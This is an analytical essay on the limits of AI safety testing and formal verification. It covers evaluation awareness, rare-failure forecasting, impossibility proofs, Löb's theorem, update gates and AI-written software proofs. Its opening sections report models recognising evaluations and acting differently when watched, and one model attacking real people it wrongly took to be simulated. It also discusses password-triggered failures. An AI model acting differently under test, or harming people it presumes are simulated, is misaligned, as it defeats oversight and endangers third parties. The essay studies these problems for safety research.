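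Capable models are also harder to test because, unlike aircraft software, they may recognise the test. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

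A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, so suspicion of a test in 96% of runs does not show how informative the results are. At worst, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and only the other 4% of runs are informative. Thirty thousand passes would then count as 1,200, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 400 rather than one in 10,000. Even that estimate would be optimistic, because the situations in which a model suspects nothing are unlikely to be a random sample.

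The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. These tests therefore seem to have overestimated the failure rate, perhaps because the models guessed wrongly what the testers wanted. Overestimating failure is less dangerous than underestimating it, but repeating the tests would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

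Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. Its investigators searched for cases where awareness of a test influenced what the model chose to do, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

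Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes sense, because a model that misbehaves whenever it thinks its situation is simulated will sometimes be wrong. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence, and if stronger models continue to get better at spotting tests, each pass will provide less evidence.

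### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A pass-or-fail result contains very little information. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a dangerous one on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This gives testers a number even for prompts that passed.

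They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. An invented example shows the pattern they rely on:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | −8 |
| 100 | 1.8% | −4 |
| 1,000 | 14% | −2 |
| 10,000 | 37% | −1 |
| 100,000 | 61% | −0.5 |

Here the logarithm halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. A tester who has tried 100 prompts and seen no probability above 1.8% can continue the pattern and predict that 10,000 prompts will include one that succeeds more than a third of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. It shows that the top end of many different distributions takes one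 of a few standard shapes.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of using the extremes, was too low 72% of the time. When the first method used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does as an agent.

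A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a plain test with no failures in 900 attempts gives no estimate of the worst prompt. The improvement depends on two assumptions. The first is that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, so the forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The second is that the ten highest probabilities already show the shape of the extreme tail. A model that behaves well unless the prompt contains a secret password would break the second assumption, because its results on ordinary prompts would not reveal what the password does. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and think the method could extend to billions of queries, which is plausible but hard to check.

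### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

White-box access lets testers search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often a small language model will produce a particular token on random prompts when that output is too rare to observe by sampling.

One way to estimate a very low failure rate is importance sampling. Suppose a model fails only if three particular words appear in three particular places, and each appears there independently in one prompt in a thousand. The failure rate is then one in a billion. A tester can generate prompts in which each word appears half the time, so that one prompt in eight fails. Each word is now 500 times more common than usual, so the tester counts each failing prompt as (1/500)³, or 8 billionths, of a failure. The average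 across all prompts is 1/8 × 8 billionths, or one in a billion, and a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate it well. The tester has to know which words to favour, and Wu and Hilton use the model's internals to guide the search for them.

The other approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The tester records the activations for each of many ordinary prompts, splits each recording into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even though no actual prompt did. The method is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

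Importance sampling did better in these experiments. For one of the small models, the two versions of importance sampling had average losses of 2.2 and 3.3 over eight kinds of prompt, where lower is better. The best activation method had a loss of 3.8, and a method that always gave the same estimate had a loss of 6.5.

Later work found weaknesses in both. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no failing prompt for the rarest outputs, and its estimate then drops to zero. This is the worst kind of error for safety, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Activation methods tend to overestimate, because the parts they treat as independent are merely uncorrelated. The paper proposes a way to score estimates that accounts for the consequences of both errors, and a method that divides a rare event into more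 common steps. For example, an event that happens once in a billion prompts might be divided into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. A tester can estimate each step from perhaps a thousand samples and multiply the results, using 9,000 samples in total.

To use the stepwise method, a tester needs a score that rises as prompts get closer to causing a failure. Many failures probably have near misses that such a score could detect, and more computing power and better search should make those near misses easier to find. A failure that depends on a secret password has none, since a guess with one wrong character can look no better than any other guess. For a model with such a failure, the method's estimate would be at or near zero, however many samples the tester took.

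## Two impossibility proofs from 2026, examined premise by premise

Random testing can miss a failure triggered only by a secret password, no matter how many tests are run. Two papers from 2026 make the much broader claim that no verifier can fully guarantee the safety of a general AI system. Most of their mathematics is correct, but their conclusions depend on assumptions about what a verifier may examine and which systems it has to judge.

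### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal's *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026) derived the trilemma from three separate barriers. The May 2026 revision, *No Certificate for Alignment*, keeps two of them and concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

The revision is stronger without the barrier that Agarwal dropped. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activations but not its outputs. Agarwal argued that the original and swapped networks could differ in alignment and that no behavioural test could tell them apart. But the same paper required alignment to depend on what a system computes, not on how its parameters are arranged, so two networks that agree on every possible input cannot differ in alignment.

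The first remaining theorem is that no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier at any speed. For finite ReLU networks, the limit follows from NP-completeness, so it holds only if P ≠ NP.

The second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with a threshold classifier, which has a single parameter θ. For example, a filter could give each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and block the message if the score is at least θ. The filter is safe if it blocks every message that scores τ or more, which means θ ≤ τ. Suppose a tester has to choose *n* scores to try before learning τ, and sees only whether the filter blocks a message with each score.

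1. The *n* scores divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, and at least one gap is 1/(*n* + 1) wide or wider.
2. Suppose τ lies in the middle of that gap. A safe filter with θ just below τ and an unsafe one with θ just above it then respond identically to every test.
3. A sound verifier cannot approve the unsafe filter, so it must also reject every safe filter whose θ lies in the lower half of the gap.
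4. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the verifier wrongly rejects a safe filter with probability at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)).

That is 5% for nine tests and 0.05% for 999, and no finite number of tests brings it to zero. The limit comes from a lack of information, so even a proof that P = NP would not help.

Even here, the figure depends on restricting what the tester knows and how they can choose tests. A tester who knows τ needs only one test, of a message that scores exactly τ. A tester who doesn't know τ but can choose each test after seeing the last result can halve the range containing θ each time, and locates θ to within a thousandth after ten tests. These shortcuts work because the filter's response changes only once between scores of 0 and 1. A large network's response may change anywhere, so its testers have no such shortcut.

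### A verifier that reads the parameters

A verifier with white-box access to the filter can read θ and compare it with τ, which gives the right answer immediately, without any testing. So the paper's own example has a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable.

This is possible because the second theorem assumes that the verdict depends only on the answers to a finite number of queries. The March version of the paper justifies a similar assumption with the words "This follows from polynomial runtime", but it does not follow, because a program can read all of a network's weights in time proportional to their number, and the weights determine the output for every input, including those nobody has tried.

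An unlimited range of inputs also doesn't defeat a white-box verifier by itself. The output of ReLU(*x*) + 1 is at least 1 for every number *x*, because ReLU never gives a negative result. Agarwal uses the same kind of reasoning when describing a verifier that is sound and complete but slow. The verifier checks the network's linear regions one by one, which covers infinitely many inputs without querying any of them.

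The second theorem therefore limits only black-box testing, which still matters because outsiders often have no other access to a model. But for finite networks of the kind in the first theorem, only the conjecture that P ≠ NP rules out a white-box verifier with all three properties. Under the heading "Scaling does not dissolve either barrier", Agarwal writes that engineers will not eventually remove these barriers. This is true for systems that can run any program with unlimited memory. For finite networks, the claim rests on a very plausible conjecture about the hardest cases and a theorem about verifiers that cannot inspect the network.

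Agarwal's practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which of the three properties they gave up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure as accurate, but points out that it comes from an internal set of prompts and puts no limit on behaviour outside that set.

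### What the 32-unit experiment measured

Agarwal also trained a small network to demonstrate the trilemma. It has two inputs, 32 hidden ReLUs and one output, which must be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal tried to certify this property by range calculation alone (interval bound propagation), on ten nested boxes within that input region. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive on larger ones. For the whole region, it proved only that the output is at least 0.0002. Agarwal presents this shortfall as the gap that the second theorem guarantees.

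However, that theorem is about verifiers that make queries, and interval bound propagation uses the weights. A likelier explanation is that the method ignores how neurons' values depend on each other, as the range analyser did when it missed that *x* − *x* is always 0. For example, if the output is 1 + ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) and *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, the method gives a lower bound of 0.5, although the output is always 1. More computation tightens this bound. If we cut the range of *x* into ten equal pieces and apply the method to each, the lower bound rises to 0.95.

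An exact answer was also easy to compute. Each of the 32 ReLUs switches on along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value on each piece occurs at a corner, and a laptop could check every corner almost instantly.

Agarwal does not report such a check, and without one we don't know whether the network has the property. The network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points. If some of its errors lie inside the region, the property is false and the verifier was right not to certify it. Agarwal also trained the network only on sampled points, whereas the work cited for the method, by Gowal and colleagues, is about training networks to be verifiable with it. The 49% figure is therefore evidence of little more than how one low-compute method performed on one network that wasn't trained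 for it.

### Does safety survive self-modification?

The second part of Gumbau Mezquita's June 2026 paper is about systems that rewrite themselves. It represents self-modification as a rule Φ that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status (safe or unsafe) will stay the same after the next step.

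The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having a status that survives Φ. This property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program counts as "safe" if it answers every input, and Φ keeps its answer to input 0 and deletes all the others. A program that never answers is unsafe before and after the change, so its status survives, while a program that answers every input goes from safe to unsafe.

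Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even when we *know* the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This stronger claim does not follow from the theorem, and the example contradicts it. The example's rule makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right whenever it starts from a safe program. The prediction was difficult only because we did not know whether the present version was safe.

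The stronger conclusion is true of some other update rules. Suppose a drug-pump program always gives a dose of zero, and its update rule replaces it with a program that runs some computation and gives a dose of 50 millilitres if the computation ends. The current program is obviously safe, but its replacement is safe only if the computation never ends, which no algorithm can determine in every case.

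From this, Gumbau Mezquita infers that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are narrow rather than general. But suppose the pump's controller may rewrite itself freely, while a small fixed program blocks any dose above 10 millilitres. The pump's behaviour can keep changing forever, and a single proof about the small program covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply once designers restrict the permitted changes, and counts the restriction as a loss of generality. The pump loses only the changes that would let a dose above 10 millilitres through.

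### Accepting only successors that come with a proof

For properties that a simple filter cannot enforce, a system could require a machine-checked proof of safety before adopting a new version. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the checker "remains fast and tractable", but objects that the system will have to reject safe changes whose proofs are too long.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation more exactly for an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update. No gate that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else, because someone can write an update that works like `reverse` and performs well only if the gate rejects it. Hiding the gate's code makes this update harder to write, but the update still exists.

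A gate that accepts only proven improvements is sound, but it misses infinitely many real ones, because an algorithm can list everything that a fixed set of axioms proves, but no algorithm can list all the true improvements. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar result by measuring the complexity of the cases to be judged. No fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, so the paper recommends certificates for individual cases instead.

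A system can miss infinitely many improvements without slowing down much, just as a language model can make infinitely many errors and still be reliable. If the gate rejects a useful update for lack of a proof, developers can look for a proof or write a different update that achieves the same thing. How often they succeed depends on the updates they want and the strength of their provers, and more capable AI directly helps them succeed more often.

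Gumbau Mezquita's other objection is that a new version acts without a certificate for a while if it starts work before the checker has finished. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the check is complete, which delays the improvement but doesn't interrupt the service.

A more serious weakness is that a gate protects only what it measures. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of updates in which a sound gate is right every time and the system still gets worse. Suppose the gate counts how many of ten tasks a system solves within a time limit. The first version can solve all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes one more task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the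 evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

### Who supervises the supervisor?

People might also ask a second AI to supervise the first, and a third to supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about this regress assumes that every supervisor is also a general AI that modifies itself. In that case, no algorithm can certify in advance that a supervisor will remain a good one, so the top supervisor is uncertified no matter how many are added.

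This reasoning fails for a supervisor that only checks proofs, since a kernel can verify proofs it could never have found. It always finishes on a given proof, and nobody has to let it modify itself. The tower can then stop at the first level, with a program short enough for people to study and reimplement independently. People still have to trust that program, its axioms and the hardware, but they don't need a new supervisor each time the AI becomes more capable.

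Gumbau Mezquita adds that any supervisor weaker than the AI must have blind spots. In the proof, the supervisor sees how the AI behaves on a limited set of inputs, and the AI misbehaves on some other input. Agarwal's second theorem rests on the same assumption. Gumbau Mezquita defends it by arguing that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many cases. That is true of testing, but the short proof about the list-copying program covers infinitely many lists.

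The regress is a real problem when nobody can state the requirement precisely. A proof checker cannot judge whether medical advice is sound, so the supervisor has to be a person or an AI that uses judgement, and others must decide whether to trust that judgement. Weak judges can also have provable limits. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that for some language models, no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Moser and colleagues observe that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, since such a gate is not a fixed algorithm. The theorems therefore don't rule out human oversight, but this is not evidence that it works well.

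### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even an AI that relies entirely on proofs has trouble justifying its trust in them. Suppose an AI reasons from a set of axioms *T* and takes an action only if it has a proof from *T* that the action is safe. To prove that a faster successor with the same policy will be safe, it seems to need the statement "whenever *T* proves that an action is safe, the action is safe". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the AI would have to endorse every judgement its successor might make, although it cannot even affirm that its own current reasoning is sound.

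The reason is Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for any logical system at least as powerful as Peano Arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*", then *T* proves *X*.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*" only if it can also prove *X*. The argument assumes that *T* proves this conditional and uses a sentence *C* that means "if *T* proves *C*, then *X*". Such sentences exist for much the same reason that a program can contain a description of its own text.

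1. If *T* proves *C*, it has proved "if *T* proves *C*, then *X*". It can also prove that it proves *C*, by checking the proof step by step. Putting these together, it proves *X*.
2. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *C*, then *T* proves *X*". With the sentence we supposed it could prove, this gives "if *T* proves *C*, then *X*".
3. But that is *C*, so *T* has now proved *C*. It can check this proof as well, and therefore proves *X*.

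Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when *X* is the statement 0 = 1. If *T* proved its own consistency, it would prove that *T* never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, or the stronger claim that everything it proves is true.

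Such a proof would give little assurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can also prove its own soundness. Confidence in a set of axioms has to come from elsewhere, such as long use without anyone finding a contradiction.

The problem also arises only when the safety proof depends on the successor reasoning correctly. The proof that a small program blocks large doses does not depend on how the controller reasons. Similarly, a fixed gate that requires a new proof for each update never needs *T* to prove that *T* is sound. A system can even approve a successor's reasoning in general if it has stronger axioms. If it adds the axiom that *T* is sound, it can endorse a successor that uses *T*, but that successor cannot endorse another that also uses *T*, so some logical strength is lost at each handover.

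In research on this problem, an agent is called "tiling" if its successors preserve its properties. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the failure of proof-based trust between such agents the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three standard assumptions about knowledge or belief, combined with sentences that refer to themselves, and constructs two logics that avoid it.

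Another approach uses probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers keep their properties. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Neither approach offers the certainty of a proof, and small risks can add up over many generations.

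### Why statistical gates run into trouble over many updates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep the total risk limited while the system goes on improving. In round *n*, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires two things:

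- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so that total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so that the system never stops accepting improvements.

If each round offers one safe change and one unsafe one, these sums are the expected numbers of unsafe and safe changes that the gate accepts. Even a constant error rate of one in a million violates the first condition, because the expected number of errors grows without limit. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time. For example, if δₙ = 1/*n*², the total stays below 1.65 however long the process continues.

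The trouble is that a stricter gate also rejects more good changes. Suppose the gate gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the threshold is so high that unsafe changes almost never pass, safe ones rarely pass either. In general, Scrivens shows that

TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

where *C* and β depend on how much the two groups overlap and β is less than 1. When δₙ falls like 1/*n*², or any other power of *n* that keeps the total risk finite, TPRₙ falls fast enough to keep the total number of accepted improvements finite too, provided the overlap meets a mild technical condition.

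The next table is for bell curves one standard deviation apart, with the thresholds set so that the gate accepts an average of one unsafe change in total.

| Rounds | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted | Total of safe changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

A sound gate that accepted half of all safe changes would accept 500,000 of them over a million rounds.

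Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the impossibility. If δₙ falls more slowly, like 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the total risk is still finite, and the best statistical gate can accept an unlimited number of improvements. But for bell curves the number accepted grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of rounds, so the practical difference is small.

A better gate makes a much larger difference. If the two averages were five standard deviations apart, a gate could accept about 600,000 safe changes in a million rounds by the same formula. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical systems, which would allow fewer than two safe changes. More capable AI could increase the separation by judging changes better, or reduce it by proposing bad changes that look good.

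A gate can also run more tests on each change. If the errors in different tests are independent, averaging *k* tests increases the separation by a factor of √*k*. Starting from a separation of one, about 50 tests per change would be enough to accept half of the safe changes and only one unsafe change in a trillion. This avoids the theorem's limit, because the theorem assumes a bound on how well the gate can separate safe changes from unsafe ones, but it fails if all the tests miss the same flaws. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gate of this general kind, which accepts an update only with statistical evidence of improvement and budgets the risk of error across the whole run. The paper's experiments measure the trade-off between wrong updates, missed improvements and the resources used for verification.

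Proof-based gates are exempt because a sound gate has δₙ = 0 in every round, so it never has to become stricter. In a simple example from Scrivens, a system is known to be safe by a margin *m*, and changing its parameters by a distance *d* alters its behaviour by at most *L* × *d*. Every change smaller than *m*/*L* is then safe, and the gate accepts exactly those changes.

The difference between the two kinds of gate comes from the information each gate uses, although Scrivens calls it architectural. Distance from the starting point is also a score, and a statistical gate that used it with the same threshold would make no errors either. The inequality assumes that unsafe changes occur wherever safe ones do, but every change within the threshold distance is safe. The proof is valuable because it identifies such a region.

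For large networks, the regions are still tiny. Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. All 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. "Safe" meant only that the model's error measure for predicting text stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens also estimated *L* from random samples, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. With a mathematically derived *L*, the region for a model of about seven billion parameters has room for roughly two training steps. To go further, someone has to show that the new version is safe and draw a new region around it. The second condition does not account for this work, because it counts changes without measuring progress, so a system could accept infinitely many changes and never leave the small region where it started.

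## Software proofs written by AI

A gate that accepts only proved updates is useful only if writing the proofs is practical. For decades it rarely was, but in 2026 language models did most of the proof writing on several large projects, which makes it easier to see how much of the verification gap was engineering-bound.

### What a proved program used to cost

The usual benchmark is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its team, at the Australian research centre NICTA, announced the proof in 2009 and put the total effort at about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the seL4 proof itself, and the rest into reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Counting only the 11 person-years spent on the proof, the team verified about 800 lines of C per person-year, or three or four per working day. The work also exposed 144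 defects in C code the team had already tested.

Large proofs in mathematics were rare too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists Georges Gonthier's 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem as a landmark. The proof is about 60,000 lines of Rocq.

At such prices, verification made sense for a kernel or a compiler, but little sense for the many small libraries that applications use to read images, fonts and documents, even though attackers often get in through such code.

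### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem took on such libraries in the project they published in October 2026. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to a piece of code and watches for crashes. Each test needs a harness, a small program that passes the input to the library. For a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, a harness looks roughly like this:

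```
test(data):
    tree = parse(data)
    if parsing succeeded:
        text = print(tree)
        free the memory used by text and tree
```

The harness does not specify the correct output. The tester only expects that nothing will break, whatever `data` the fuzzer picks. To turn the test into a theorem, one replaces the fuzzer's choices with "for every":

*For every `data` smaller than 64 MB, the compiled harness exits normally when it runs on `data`, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

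EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property this way. Claude proved it for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. On this wording the program must exit, so each theorem also proves that one program halts on a limited range of inputs.

Rocq has no built-in notion of a program "exiting normally", so the theorem needs a mathematical model of the computer. The project modelled RISC-V, an open and fairly simple set of processor instructions. The model defines how each instruction changes the contents of the registers and memory. The project also modelled the parts of Linux that the programs rely on, such as the handling of requests for more memory.

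The proofs are about the compiled instructions, not the C code, which makes them longer but means that people don't have to trust the compiler. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A binary of 18,000 instructions takes some 600,000 of those lines, or about 33 per instruction. Keles gives a billion lines for the same project, so the two counts presumably include different things. Nobody needs to read the proofs, because Rocq's kernel checks them.

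Comparing seL4's 20 person-years with the time Claude took doesn't give a meaningful speed-up, because most of what Claude proved is weaker. The seL4 team proved that their code does what a detailed specification requires, while most of Claude's theorems establish only that nothing goes wrong. A parser that turned every file into an empty tree would satisfy them. But OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

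### What a proof about a parser involves

cJSON, a small JSON parser written in C, illustrates what such a proof involves. Much of what the prover must establish is simple. Suppose the input is `["ab`, which ends in the middle of a string. A parser that did not check the input's length would keep looking for the closing quotation mark in whatever lies next in memory. cJSON compares its position with the length before it reads each character, so it stops at the end and reports an error. The invariant is that the position never exceeds the length. The loop must end because the number of characters left falls with each step. Turing described this method of proof in 1949.

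Nested lists need a different argument. For an input like `[[[[`, the parser calls itself once for every bracket. Each unfinished call occupies some of the stack, an area of memory that Linux usually limits to 8 MB. An input of nearly 64 MB could contain more than 60 million opening brackets, enough unfinished calls to overflow the stack and crash the program. By default, cJSON rejects input nested more than 1,000 levels deep. A prover therefore has to show that the parser counts the levels correctly and that 1,000 calls fit on the stack.

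Each of these arguments takes a few lines when stated about the C code. For the compiled program, the prover must also state which register holds the position at each instruction and which stack addresses hold saved values, and show that no other write has changed them. The proof must also cover the C library routines that the parser uses, such as the memory allocator, because they are part of the binary. These details account for much of the proofs' length. Working through them is tedious but requires few new ideas, so labour was the obstacle, and a prover that does not tire helps a great deal.

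### When a proof gets stuck

If cJSON had no limit on nesting, the prover would fail to show that one more recursive call fits on the stack, because a file with enough opening brackets would overflow it. A developer could then add the limit, and the proof would succeed for the repaired program.

OpenNET reports that in the Anthropic project, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, now listed as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. According to Anthropic, some of the bugs had gone undetected for years in libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing.

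Even an unfinished proof can be useful in this way. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that this kind of run does not yet show whether the code is correct.

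Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, has published a detailed account of how proofs expose bugs. To save time, Monad accepts transactions a few blocks before it executes them, so it relies on slightly old account balances. If a sender then cannot pay the fee, the chain halts. The designers therefore reserved 10 MON (Monad's currency) in each account for fees, with some exceptions, and set out to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee.

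The first version of the design checked only the balance of the person who sent a transaction. Suppose Alice has authorised a program to act for her account, and Bob sends a transaction that triggers the program to give away all her money. The check passes because Bob's balance is fine, but Alice can no longer pay the fee for her next transaction, which may already have been accepted. A proof of the theorem must show that Alice still has enough after Bob's transaction, which checking Bob's balance does not establish. The engineers found the error in 2025 while writing the proof by hand, and fixed it by checking every account whose balance a transaction changes, except smart contracts. In June 2026 they gave the faulty design to Claude Opus 4.8, which missed this bug but found another that was perhaps more subtle.

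Category Labs also tested several models on a bug in a later design that let users change the size of their reserve. A dash means the engineers report no such trial.

| Model | Reviewing the design without a proof | Working with a formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | – | Found it when asked for a counterexample |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Found it | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Missed it | Found it |
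| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | Missed it and reported false bugs | Found it by reading an older proof |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Found it | – |

In these trials, proofs helped models that would otherwise have missed the bug, and newer models needed that help less. Category Labs warns that the sample is very small and that the newer models may have seen the earlier proofs in training.

The engineers also report that AI agents often spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. In a third case, Opus 4.8 reviewed Monad's C++ code and missed a bug. Given a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it produced a bogus one. It found the bug only when the engineers asked for a counterexample. A proof assistant would have rejected the bogus proof, but the engineers still would not have known whether to keep looking for a valid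 one.

The obvious remedy is to search for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, but both searches may run for a long time without finding anything. The people paying for them then have to decide when to give up.

### Why Rice's theorem did not prevent this

Anthropic and Theorem needed separate proofs for 239 programs they had chosen. Rice's theorem rules out only a verifier for every program, which they did not need. Claude could have failed on any number of other programs without affecting those results. When a proof failed because of a bug, they could also fix the program and try again.

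The limit on input size also makes the property decidable in principle, but the number of inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Claude succeeded because the programs are safe for reasons that a proof can express, such as a parser's check on its position. Vardi made a similar observation about programs that terminate.

A theorem that covers only inputs below 64 MB can miss bugs that larger inputs trigger. For example, it would not rule out a bug in a program that counts the bytes of its input with a 32-bit counter, which fails only at about 4 GB.

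The total of 239 is also not a success rate. OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects, and to estimate how an AI prover would do on the others, we would need to know how the 123 libraries were selected and how many attempts failed. The project shows that such proofs have become practical for many real libraries, but not necessarily for all.

### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and with a larger C library called glibc. The project's binaries used a simpler library, musl. A proof about one compiled version does not automatically carry over to another, because the instructions are different.

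The security company Zellic has worked on this problem with a partner, V12, since mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates how much harder the new target is. The musl routine for comparing two pieces of text, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions and four branches. The glibc version that Zellic had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it by hand for particular processors. Even a simple C program on x86 typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts.

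By 30 October, Zellic had a Lean proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux launches it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The theorem covers every run and guarantees that any run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, but it limits what the program can output if one occurs. It also assumes a specific processor and that Linux never refuses certain memory requests.

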